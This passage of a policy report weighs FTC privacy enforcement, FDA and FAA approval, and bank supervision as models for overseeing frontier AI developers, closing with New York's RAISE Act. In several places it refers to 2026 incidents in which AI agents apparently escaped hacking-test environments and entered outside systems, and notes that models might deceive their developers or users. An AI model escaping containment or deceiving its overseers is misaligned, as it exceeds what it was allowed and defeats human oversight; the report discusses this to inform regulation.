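The FTC relied on outside assessors to monitor companies under its orders. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, Berkeley law professor Chris Hoofnagle argues that consumer regulators typically turn to monitoring because they generally lack the authority and political will to impose fines that would change a dominant company's behaviour.

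The Google and Facebook orders required each company to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for twenty years. FTC officials often called these reviews audits, but *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) shows that they were much weaker. Both companies chose attestation, in which management describes the privacy programme and the assessor looks for evidence that the description is true. Google's programme consisted of seven points, such as having a written programme, having employees who worked on it and having a process for assessing risks. A privacy policy on the website or a training course for staff could count as evidence. Google's first assessment gave the company a clean report for a period that included the Safari tracking, which the public version of the assessment does not mention.

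Facebook's programme consisted of nine assertions backed by 61 controls, according to its letter to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), concluded that the controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. Ortutay (2018) reports in *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* that it is not clear whether Facebook told PwC.

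Even a fully informed assessor might have passed the programme, because assessors were checking whether Facebook followed its own procedures, and a company can do that while misleading its users. Facebook had built its platform to let apps collect data about users' friends, so the important question was whether those friends had understood and agreed. Gray found no sign in the redacted reports that assessors had examined consent or traced where personal data went.

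PwC did notice a related problem in its first assessment, in 2013, when it warned that Facebook had little evidence of checking how phone makers and other device manufacturers handled the user data they could access. Facebook responded by changing the control so that it only had to get manufacturers to agree to its data policy, not check that they complied, and PwC's next two assessments found no exceptions, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). The public learned of the warning only in 2018, when a senator released a letter from Facebook, as TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* reported.

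FTC staff did read the assessments. Emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018) show that staff questioned whether PwC had looked at the effect of Facebook's acquisitions. PwC addressed its 2015 answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. The answer confirmed that the assessment excluded acquired businesses that still operated independently. PwC also offered to speak to FTC staff directly, but the FTC was still relying on an examiner that Facebook had hired.

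David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated the orders, told MLex that the agency would probably write them differently with hindsight. The FTC did write the 2019 Facebook order differently. It requires the assessor to do its own fact-finding and testing, bars Facebook from misleading the assessor, and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. Simons also told a senator that year that the FTC had "effectively removed" Facebook's earlier assessor and others by declining to re-approve those that had not been rigorous enough, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019).

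The stricter terms seem to have helped. In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on Meta, Facebook's parent company, and pointed to serious gaps that the new assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta (2024) disputed the FTC's preliminary findings and said it had exceeded the requirements.

An FTC settlement with a frontier developer would need the stricter kind of review. An attestation could confirm that the developer had a written containment policy and that its engineers had taken a course on it. To find out whether the policy worked, an independent tester would have to try to get an agent out of the test environment. Proposals to use licensed private verifiers for AI raise the same questions about who picks the examiner and who sets the standard.

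### Orders to delete models

The FTC has also adapted its remedies to machine learning. Its privacy settlements had long required companies to delete data they had collected wrongly. But a company that has trained a model on the data can delete the data and keep most of the benefit, so the FTC began to demand that companies delete the models as well.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition software. NBC News reported on the company's practices in 2019. The FTC later alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures.

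The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is more relevant to AI safety. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches, leading staff to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. The FTC called Rite Aid's use of the system unfair, partly because the company had not tested its accuracy beforehand or monitored its errors afterwards. Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any models built from them. The case is a useful precedent for treating poor testing of an AI system as an unfair practice. But the people harmed were consumers in Rite Aid's shops, which made injury much easier to show than in the 2026 hacking incidents.

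An order to delete a frontier model could worry a developer more than a fine, because replacing the model would take months and cost a great deal. The FTC probably could not obtain such an order without the developer's agreement. Everalbum was a small company that had already shut its app, and Rite Aid was in bankruptcy. Neither case tested whether a court would make a company destroy a general-purpose model because some of its training data was tainted.

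Deletion is also a poor remedy for dangerous behaviour. The FTC uses it to stop companies profiting from data they had no right to use, but a model trained entirely on lawful data can still break out of a test environment. If someone has already copied the model, deleting the developer's version leaves that copy in place.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Because companies usually settled, the FTC's authority over data security went largely untested in the appeals courts until two companies fought back.

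Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the agency had never told companies what standard to meet. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. It held that the statute's general test for unfairness gave the company fair notice, especially after hackers had succeeded. Under that reasoning, the FTC would not have to issue a rule on containing AI agents before suing a developer over a serious failure.

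The LabMD case limited what the FTC can demand after it wins. A LabMD employee installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about roughly 9,300 patients. In 2018 an appeals court assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but still threw out the FTC's order as too vague. The FTC can therefore sue a company for failing to meet a general standard, but cannot simply order it to meet that standard in future.

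The agency responded by strengthening its data security orders, as PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* reports. The 2019 Facebook order, for example, requires the company to encrypt passwords and to scan regularly for any stored in readable form. These requirements are specific enough for a court to enforce. Lasting instructions for AI would be harder to write, because an order can run for twenty years and a test environment that can contain today's models may not be able to contain next year's. The FTC can reopen and amend an order, but the company is entitled to respond and can appeal.

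### How many people did this work?

The FTC set up its privacy division in 2006 with just over 30 staff. Solove and Hartzog later counted about 45. In 2019 Simons told Congress the agency had about 40 people working full time on privacy and data security. The UK's data protection authority had about 500 employees, although it also handled freedom of information. Over those thirteen years Facebook grew from a network for students into a company with $55.8 billion in annual revenue.

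Few of the FTC's privacy staff were technologists, and Gray notes that the agency had a limited budget and often hired outside consultants for technical questions. In February 2023 the FTC created an Office of Technology to bring in more engineers and data scientists. But the agency as a whole has since been shrinking. In May 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut its staff from about 1,200 to about 1,100. Those employees also handle mergers, scams and false advertising.

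### What would carry over to frontier AI?

The record supports the view that a general power can keep up with technology. Congress banned unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and the FTC has since applied that ban to website policies, tracking cookies and facial recognition. Nobody can list in advance all the ways frontier models might harm people, so a law that doesn't need such a list is valuable.

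The FTC's record on detection is much worse. Journalists exposed the practices at Google, Facebook, Everalbum and Rite Aid, and Twitter reported itself. Outsiders may find it even harder to spot problems at frontier developers. Mayer could discover Google's cookies because the code ran in people's browsers, but developers test unreleased models on their own computers. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents only because they had entered its systems. Outsiders would have no way to notice an agent that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network.

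For rare and severe harms, late detection matters more than weak fines. The FTC could end Twitter's misuse of phone numbers after six years and still protect users afterward, but it could not undo a biological attack. Larger fines would help less than they do in privacy cases, because the damage could exceed what the company is worth, and raising a fine above that amount gives the company no further reason to be careful. An agency trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to learn about near misses, and the FTC's record gives little reason to expect that it would discover them on its own.

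The agency's defenders blame Congress for much of this. Simons and colleagues described the FTC as a law enforcement agency "(and not a regulator)" that could get only what it could win in court or negotiate. They said its statute, then more than 100 years old, did not let it decide how much data Facebook could collect. IAPP likewise concluded that the FTC had probably done as much as it could with limited resources and constant challenges to its authority. Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove were more hopeful, arguing in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019) that the agency could do the job with help from Congress.

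This defence is convincing on fines and staffing, which Congress controls. It is less convincing on the assessments, because the FTC agreed to their terms. Gray points out that the orders also let the FTC demand relevant documents from the companies within ten days, and that it could have insisted on better assessments or carried out its own. The FTC obtained the much stricter 2019 Facebook order under the same statute.

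Better funding and first-offence fines would therefore solve only part of the problem for frontier AI. Congress would also have to require developers to report incidents, and the FTC would need engineers to examine companies routinely, before anyone complained. This would be closer to bank supervision than to anything the FTC has done in privacy.

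## Can sectoral agencies cover a general-purpose technology?

Some sectoral agencies, unlike the FTC in its privacy work, examine products before the public can use them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews riskier medical devices before patients receive them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Both employ specialists and can keep a product off the market. A government could make each agency like these responsible for AI in its own industry.

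### The case for regulating by use

Supporters of sectoral oversight argue that AI does harm when somebody uses it. A model cannot affect who gets a loan, for example, until a bank uses it to assess applications. An agency that regulates an activity can therefore regulate the AI used in it, and can indirectly influence the companies that build that AI. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) gives the example of New York City, which forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. The city regulates employers, but software companies that want to sell to them have to build tools that can pass the audit.

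Supporters also argue that the uses of AI differ too much for one regulator. A 2023 commentary on the website of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, contrasts the risks of AI in transport or policing with those in music or gaming. It concedes that gathering technical experts in one place may have some advantage, but argues that this would do little or nothing to improve decisions about whether and how to regulate each use. An agency responsible for every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and duplicate some of the work of dozens of other agencies.

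Another premise of the argument is that the agency that knows an industry best can best judge harm in it. For example, a missed tumour usually harms a patient more than a false alarm does, and FDA staff have long experience deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed tumour. An expert in machine learning could measure both error rates without knowing how to weigh one against the other.

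MacCarthy applied the same reasoning to the new digital regulator he wanted Congress to create. It would police AI on social media, search engines and online marketplaces but have no authority over companies that provide general-purpose models. He left open whether another body should oversee those companies. Anton Korinek, a Brookings scholar, and others thought one should. According to MacCarthy, they argued that the job requires extraordinary skill in machine learning but not necessarily knowledge of any particular business, and that other agencies could draw on that skill.

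### Where regulating by use fails

The case for regulating AI by use is convincing for hiring tools and tumour detectors, which have one purpose and an obvious regulator. A frontier model serves every industry, so if an update makes it more likely to invent facts, banks, hospitals and law firms all get the same fault on the same day. Each of their regulators can restrict how its own firms use the model, but usually none has authority over the developer. Brookings similarly argued that separate action by each US agency does not add up to a national AI policy.

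Customers can rarely find such faults themselves. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that a dangerous tendency such as deception would probably arise during training, and that the model might deceive its own users.

Some dangerous capabilities also belong to no sector. The FDA can decide whether software is good enough to read X-rays, but it does not control whether a chatbot can teach a terrorist to make a pathogen. A model that is good at hacking could attack a bank or a hospital, and a banking regulator that made banks more secure would not protect the hospital.

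Models can also cause harm before anyone puts them to use, as in the 2026 incidents, which happened during tests. No agency regulates hacking exercises, and Hugging Face has no industry regulator. The Federalist Society commentary and MacCarthy's article date from 2023, when models mostly answered questions, so neither had to address who would handle such a case.

Supporters of regulating by use often say that it burdens innovation less. Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute this, citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules for frontier developers would have covered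 far fewer businesses, since only five to ten American firms were building frontier models. The bill is an extreme example, though. The Federalist Society commentary made a much milder proposal to look for serious risks that existing agencies miss and help those agencies deal with them.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build frontier models. The law would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development in a year. The company's duties could cover everything it does that creates risk, including how it trains, tests and stores its models, guards technical secrets and vets its staff.

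They think a threshold based on training compute would work less well, because training compute has become a poor guide to capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models do better when they have longer to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count, for example, compute used to generate artificial training data or compute used in a training run that fails and restarts. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

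The paper compares drugs with banking to explain when it makes sense to regulate a company. Once a pill has left the factory, its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A frontier model is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change the model's safeguards or connect it to new tools at any time. The Anthropic incidents support the comparison. They began with a faulty test set-up, which a rule about the company's testing procedures would have covered regardless of the model being tested.

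A spending threshold can also miss dangerous models, since a small company could make someone else's powerful, openly released model more dangerous without spending enough to reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law would still need some rules about models and uses. New York's RAISE Act already combines a test for the model with a test for the company.

Their proposal also makes possible a different kind of sectoral agency, one whose sector is AI development itself. If the law covers a handful of developers, the agency has to know those companies as well as a bank supervisor knows banks.

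### What carries over from medical devices?

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the simplest devices, such as bandages, can usually sell them without a review. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval. To get it, the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with evidence from clinical trials.

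The FDA has applied this system to AI with a narrow purpose. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for eye disease in photographs of diabetic patients' retinas and gives a result without a specialist's help. The FDA reviewed data from 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the software correctly identified about 87 per cent of patients with the disease and about 90 per cent of those without it. Reviewers could judge whether those figures were good enough because they knew who would use the software, on which patients and for what decision.

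Nobody could write such a trial for a model with open-ended uses. Device law depends on a product's intended use, which the FDA infers largely from what the maker says about it. A developer that makes no medical claims for its chatbot can therefore generally stay outside device law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, part of a study of drug regulation, finds a similar obstacle to judging whether general-purpose AI works, because its makers seldom make specific, testable claims. The institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, wants regulators to assess benefits and harms together, but without a defined benefit, a regulator has no basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

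A regulator could avoid this problem by testing for a short list of things that no model should do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and refusing any model that failed, however useful it was otherwise. Approval would then mean only that the testers had not found those dangers. The FDA's shortcut for moderate-risk devices would work badly for AI models, because a new model can have the same purpose as the last one but far greater capabilities.

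It is also unclear when a developer would need approval. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's influence over drug companies to its control over whether they can sell a drug. An AI developer, however, can use a powerful model inside its own business for months without selling it. A rule covering all internal use would solve this, but it could also subject a retailer like Walmart to regulation as an AI company.

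The FDA's rules for trials offer a better model for such cases. A company that wants to try a risky unapproved device on patients normally needs the agency's permission for the trial itself. *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), which examines what oversight of general-purpose models could learn from the FDA, lists the approval of test protocols among the agency's methods. A comparable AI rule would require developers to get their containment plans approved before running hacking tests on unreleased models. Inspectors would also have to check the actual test environment, because Anthropic's tests were already supposed to have no internet connection.

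The FDA also lets device makers plan for frequent updates. Since 2022, a maker has been able to submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review. A frontier developer could similarly agree in advance which new tools or weaker safeguards would trigger new tests, but it could not describe capabilities that it did not expect the next model to have.

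The FDA's role in producing information would be the easiest part to copy for AI. Drug companies have to do research and hand over extensive internal records, and FDA staff analyse the data themselves and sometimes reach different conclusions, as the AI Now Institute points out. The same approach would work for an AI model with no defined purpose. But the FDA also gets help from doctors and insurers, who can notice when an approved drug causes problems, and AI has few comparable professions.

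Approval takes time, which delays the benefits of new models. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, opposed a government veto over new models that the president was reportedly considering, arguing that FDA approval had held back promising medicines. The objection is stronger against a broad review of everything a model can do than against a short test for a few catastrophic capabilities.

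### The Boeing 737 MAX

An approval system works only if the agency understands what it is approving. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but it missed a fatal weakness in MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight-control software. A faulty reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS and make it repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. This caused two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed a total of 346 people.

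US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing employees acting for the FAA also approved the safety assessment for MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software.

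During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it worked at low speeds and could move part of the tail about four times as far. The inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. A House committee's 2020 report described an earlier simulator session with a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and who judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

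An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel thought delegation could be safe if the agency stayed closely involved.

The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. Its own analysis suggested that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix, and it grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so.

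Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who exercise delegated authority, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings on critical features. The FAA had already taken back the final sign-off on each new MAX in 2019, and it did not begin returning some of that work to Boeing until September 2025.

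The Boeing 737 MAX case weakens the assumption that the agency with the most knowledge of an industry can best judge harm in it. FAA staff knew aircraft, but Boeing had the important facts about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and the FAA depended on Boeing to share them. A sectoral agency would have even less direct access to the facts about a frontier model. To assess an AI system in a cockpit, for example, the FAA might have to rely on an aircraft maker that was itself relying on the model's developer.

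The FAA used its legal powers to keep the Boeing 737 MAX out of service in the United States for twenty months, until Boeing had changed the software and the agency had tested the changes. No US regulator has a comparable power designed for frontier models.

### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom adopted regulation by use as its national policy in a March 2023 white paper. The government set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, and did not create an AI regulator. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among the fields that existing law covers.

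In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this approach right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. By then the government had said it would legislate only if existing measures were inadequate and ministers had found a targeted remedy. Ministers would also have to doubt that every company would follow voluntary measures, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes these conditions.

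The Labour Party won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. In a June 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords pointed out that the government was passing a cybersecurity law that applied across sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

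The government shifted its position slightly after the summer's incidents. In October its AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He said ministers were considering how to strengthen the cybersecurity bill, including through near-miss reporting, and were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

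A week later the government tabled an amendment, but accounts of its scope differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower aim of understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. The government plans to consult industry and make further regulations, and those regulations will partly determine how far the powers reach in practice.

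On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a much more critical assessment, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it identified include weak controls on what developers do with models before release and a lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt deployment. Sectoral regulators cannot fill these gaps by applying their existing rules more strictly, because those rules mostly govern how AI is used. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release.

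On 6 December, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds nevertheless rejected both a new frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. He warned that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. These arguments concern Britain's bargaining power and would apply to any agency that tried to impose duties on foreign developers, so they are not evidence that sectoral regulators can oversee frontier AI.

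Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers would then have to weigh the cost of complying against losing British customers. But conditions of sale would not normally apply to a model that a company was still testing in California, even if the model broke into a computer in London.

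## What does financial supervision show, and why did New York choose a financial regulator?

Bank supervisors routinely examine banks from the inside, including banks under no suspicion, without waiting for a complaint, a press report or an application to sell a new product. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared frontier developers to banks because the danger in both cases depends heavily on how the company is run. New York has put the department that regulates its banks and insurers in charge of its frontier AI law.

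### How bank supervision works

To operate as a bank in the United States, a company needs a legal permission called a charter, and it must accept supervision. Examiners can read the bank's loan files, risk models and board papers without suspecting a violation or asking a court. For many years they mostly did this about once a year, to judge the quality of the bank's loans on a particular date. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how this changed in the 1990s, when financial products were developing quickly and supervisors began to assess how banks managed risk. At large banks, most discussions between examiners and managers are now about risk management, modelling and governance.

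Examiners rate each bank from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most concern). The rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market movements. It is confidential, but a bad rating can raise the premium a bank pays for deposit insurance and limit what the bank may do.

When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a private warning, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, and supervisors approve it and check progress against a timetable. If the bank falls behind, supervisors can move to a formal agreement or a public order, impose fines, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after a scandal in which staff had opened accounts without customers' permission.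 It did not lift the restriction until June 2025.

This lets supervisors act early in a way the FTC cannot. They can tell a bank to repair an "unsafe or unsound" practice before anyone has lost money, and the bank has good reason to comply because the same supervisors will be back. Their work is kept secret because a bank could face a run if people learned that examiners had doubts about it. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether supervisors are pressing a bank hard or letting its problems continue.

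Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, gets nearly all its income from fees on them, and New York's Department of Financial Services charges the companies it regulates. An agency with its own fee income does not depend on the legislature for money every year, though it may worry about losing the companies that pay the fees.

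### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful, because examiners spend the most time on the riskiest banks. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing similar companies in different Federal Reserve districts. Twelve regional Reserve Banks carry out the Fed's supervision, and each concentrates on the largest banking companies in its district. A mid-sized company might rank first in a district of small banks, while a similar company in another district ranks far below the largest. The Fed's records of examiners' hours confirmed that top-ranked companies got more attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and rating.

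The researchers then matched each top-ranked company with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25 per cent lower at the top-ranked companies, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in earnings volatility. A fall of that size reduces the risk of default about as much as raising the company's capital by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The closely supervised companies were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

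The last result is surprising, because several earlier studies had linked tougher examiners to slower lending. Supervisors may strengthen a bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want to lend more, or examiners may pass on good practice they have seen at other banks. The data cannot show which of these mattered, or rule out that top-ranked companies were safer for some unmeasured reason, such as facing less competition. Hirtle and colleagues also all worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is itself a supervisor. But the *Journal of Finance* published the final version of their paper in 2020, and separate research on the closure of local supervisory offices found that banks took more risk after their examiners moved away.

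The study supports the idea that supervision from inside a company can reduce risk without much harm to its business. But it measures the effect of extra hours from experienced examiners with a settled method, so it is weaker evidence about a new AI oversight office that has neither.

### When two examiners rate the same bank

Who does the examining also matters. Since the 1990s, federal law has made many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. The calendar is fixed in advance, so neither examiner can choose to arrive when a bank is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks under the same rules. Their data covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State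 Regulators Too Lax?*

Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

Agarwal and colleagues found it unlikely that the two examiners complemented each other, with the state doing a lighter check and the federal agency a thorough one. The states were undoing federal decisions, and they became even more lenient, relative to federal examiners, when the local economy was weak and banks most needed careful examination. States with a bigger gap in leniency between the two examiners had more bank failures, and the failed banks' assets sold at larger discounts.

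The researchers traced the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, with local unemployment having the largest effect, and also to a shortage of money and skilled staff. Concern for the local economy would be more of a problem if California examined frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there. New York has less to lose if a San Francisco company slows down. The shortage of skilled staff could be a serious problem for either state. The finding about management ratings is also discouraging for AI, because an examiner of a frontier developer would mostly be making judgements of that kind.

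### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American mortgage lender could choose its supervisor by choosing its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised companies with a national bank charter, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised those with a thrift charter, which was designed for savings institutions that specialised in home loans. Both agencies relied on fees from the companies they supervised, so each lost income when a company switched to the other.

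Supporters of this arrangement thought that competition protected banks from an overbearing regulator, while critics expected regulators to loosen their standards to attract banks. One study that Hirtle and colleagues cite found that banks switching between national and state charters typically got a better rating from their new supervisor. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the OTS. Countrywide nearly collapsed within months, and Bank of America bought it the following year.

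Washington Mutual was the OTS's largest institution, with about $300 billion in assets, and its fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. A Senate investigation found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008. The agency's leaders accepted the bank's repeated promises to fix them. They also resisted the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits and wanted to give it a lower rating, and they limited FDIC examiners' access to loan files. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. Agarwal and colleagues note that the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not agreed to take over the bank's assets.

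Competition for charters was only part of the problem. Thrifts had to concentrate on mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve also missed serious problems at the banks they oversaw. But the OTS had less reason than either to be strict with a company that supplied so much of its budget and could switch regulators. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and moved most of its work to the OCC.

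### Silicon Valley Bank

Federal Reserve examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses well before it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank jointly with the state of California, and nobody has blamed the failure on a supervisor's need for fees.

The bank took deposits from technology start-ups and grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. Most deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

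Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reported in a review seven weeks later that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2021 examiners had criticised its planning for a loss of deposits, and in 2022 they had lowered their rating of its management. That August they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, a stronger but still private measure, and had not delivered it seven months later. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the problems they found.

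Barr attributed part of this to a 2018 law that relaxed standards for banks of this size and to a change in the Fed's priorities. Staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, questioned how independent the review was and argued that supervisors already had the tools they needed. The two accounts disagree about the rules, but in both, examiners had powers they did not use in time.

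Private warnings let supervisors act early, but they can also delay stronger action, because supervisors can keep approving new plans and setting new deadlines instead. The Fed spent seven months on one memorandum, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

### New York's AI office

The RAISE Act changed a good deal after the legislature's first vote. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she got the legislature to agree to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

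The amendments made the law much milder. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The act as first signed allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The earlier version also required an annual audit by an independent third party, according to a summary on Mondaq, but the final act does not. The final act also omits the original bill's ban on large developers releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

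The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that reports to the department's head. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement works more like a register than a licence. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to reject a developer on the grounds that its models are dangerous.

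The office also receives the 72-hour incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. It must review every incident report from developers and may review reports from the public. All these documents are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the office can share them with other government bodies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report with recommended changes to the law and anonymised information about incidents.

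The RAISE Act does not give the office's staff the power to enter a developer's premises, read its test logs or question its engineers. The department can examine banks under the state's banking law, but the RAISE Act is in a different part of state law, which has no equivalent provision.

### Who enforces the act?

Lawyers' summaries disagree on who enforces the act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), which came out before the amendments, said the attorney general had exclusive authority. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote afterwards that the Department of Financial Services had broad enforcement authority. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsor also said the new office would enforce the law. Davis Polk's summary is the most accurate, explaining that the attorney general and the department each enforce certain provisions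 against large developers.

Under the enacted text, the office can penalise failures connected with registration and fees, after giving notice and holding a hearing. The attorney general enforces the safety duties by suing in court.

| What a large frontier developer does wrong | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
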